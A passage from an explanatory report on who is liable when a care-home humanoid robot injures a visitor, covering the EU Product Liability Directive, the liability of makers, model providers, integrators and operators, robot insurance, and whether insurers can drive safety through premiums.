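An independent team could investigate deaths, injuries that need hospital treatment, and near misses that recur across several sites. Investigating every minor bump as thoroughly would be wasteful. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to reduce risk, without establishing blame. A government could give an existing accident investigation body a similar role for robots used around the public, so a new agency may not be necessary.

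### Who is liable in the EU

The visitor with the broken hip could claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still covers a robot sold earlier, even if it injures someone in 2028.

The visitor would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. The Directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A court deciding whether the robot was defective must consider, among other things, the needs of its intended users, its ability to learn after sale and relevant cybersecurity requirements.

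If the visitor presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The robot breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

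A robot's fall while walking down a corridor looks like an obvious malfunction, so the third rule could help the visitor considerably, though the maker could still rebut the presumption. If technical complexity makes the visitor's case excessively difficult to prove, she may only have to show that the robot was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her harm.

Poor records can still weaken the visitor's claim. The disclosure duty covers evidence the maker has, but does not require a robot to record anything. According to the Directive's recitals, the presumption for breaching a safety requirement extends to products that lack legally required logging, but no such logging rule clearly covers an ordinary VLA. The visitor generally has three years to start a claim once she knows about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the maker may delete safety-decision data after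 one year. Her lawyer should immediately ask the home and the maker to preserve all evidence.

Several companies may share responsibility:

| Party | When it could be liable to the visitor |
|---|---|
| Robot maker | The robot was defective, including through an update or missing security fix under its control |
| Model provider | Its model was a defective component that the maker integrated or agreed to |
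| Integrator | It substantially modified the robot outside the original maker's control |
| Importer | The robot was defective and its maker is based outside the EU |
| Care home | It was negligent under national law, for example by ignoring a spill |
| Remote operator's employer | The operator was negligent, or the service counts as a defective component |

If more than one company is liable for the same damage, the visitor can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can divide the cost afterwards. She does not have to prove how much the VLA and the balance controller each contributed. A contract between the maker and the model provider cannot take away her claim. Usage terms that prohibit using a planner for safety-critical work may still affect whether a court considers the model defective and how the companies divide the cost.

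The Directive leaves negligence claims against the home to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A visitor who blames the home for poor supervision may therefore face different rules in France and Germany. In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software on its own is a product.

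### What insurance covers

Liability insurance can pay a successful claim when the defendant cannot. Large Chinese insurers, including China Pacific and Ping An, began offering cover for humanoids and similar robots in 2025. The policies are for makers, rental companies and users, and can cover both damage to the robot and liability for injuries to others. Elsewhere, the specialist broker Koop arranges liability cover for robotics companies, and Munich Re insures customers against some failures of AI models to perform as promised.

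A care home should first check that its policy covers injuries to people, because one that only replaces a broken robot would not compensate an injured visitor. The home should also ask whether the policy excludes cyberattacks, unapproved software, remote operation from another country or tasks the maker did not list. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer might argue that such an exclusion applies to a robot's planner if it is built on a language model, so the home should ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether it does.

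Insurers have no settled price for covering a humanoid among frail people. The premium must cover at least the expected cost of claims, which is the injury rate multiplied by the hours of use and the average cost of an injury. The next table combines the three injury rates calculated earlier with 5,840 hours of use a year and an assumed cost of €200,000 per serious injury.

| Injuries per hour | Expected claims cost per robot per year |
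|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | About €120 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | About €2,300 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | About €23,000 |

Those rates include minor injuries at shows, so none of these amounts is a realistic quote for a care home. They do show how little information an insurer has for setting a premium, since the lowest would barely affect a decision to buy the robot and the highest could exceed its price.

### Can insurers enforce safety?

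Insurers have improved the safety of new technologies before. Boiler insurers in the nineteenth century inspected the boilers they covered, and fire insurers supported the electrical testing laboratory that became UL. Robot insurers could also improve safety by charging less for safer designs, requiring precautions or refusing to cover dangerous uses.

Setting insurance premiums by risk requires data that do not yet exist. Suppose one robot model causes one claim per million operating hours and another causes two. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at 95% confidence, an insurer would need about 25 claims from the safer model and 50 from the other. With 1,000 robots of each model working 16 hours a day, that would take more than four years. Both makers would probably have replaced their software many times by then.

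Software also makes losses harder to spread. An insurer can usually pay for one broken hip because most of its other customers have no accident that week, but a faulty update could injure people in many homes at once. The insurer might limit its total payout for any one update, which would protect its finances but leave some residents without enough cover.

Even without a claims history, insurers can require precautions whose value is already clear, such as a barrier at a kicking demonstration, a working recorder or a staged release of updates. They are much less able to judge whether one learned balance controller is safer than another, and may exclude both from coverage.

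Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that someone can pay for harm. A government could also require insurers to share anonymized claims, operating hours and software versions with a public safety body, so that other operators could learn what went wrong even when a family's settlement is confidential. Until such data accumulate, a low premium is weak evidence that the care-home robot is safe, because the insurer may just be competing for customers or may have excluded the most serious risks.
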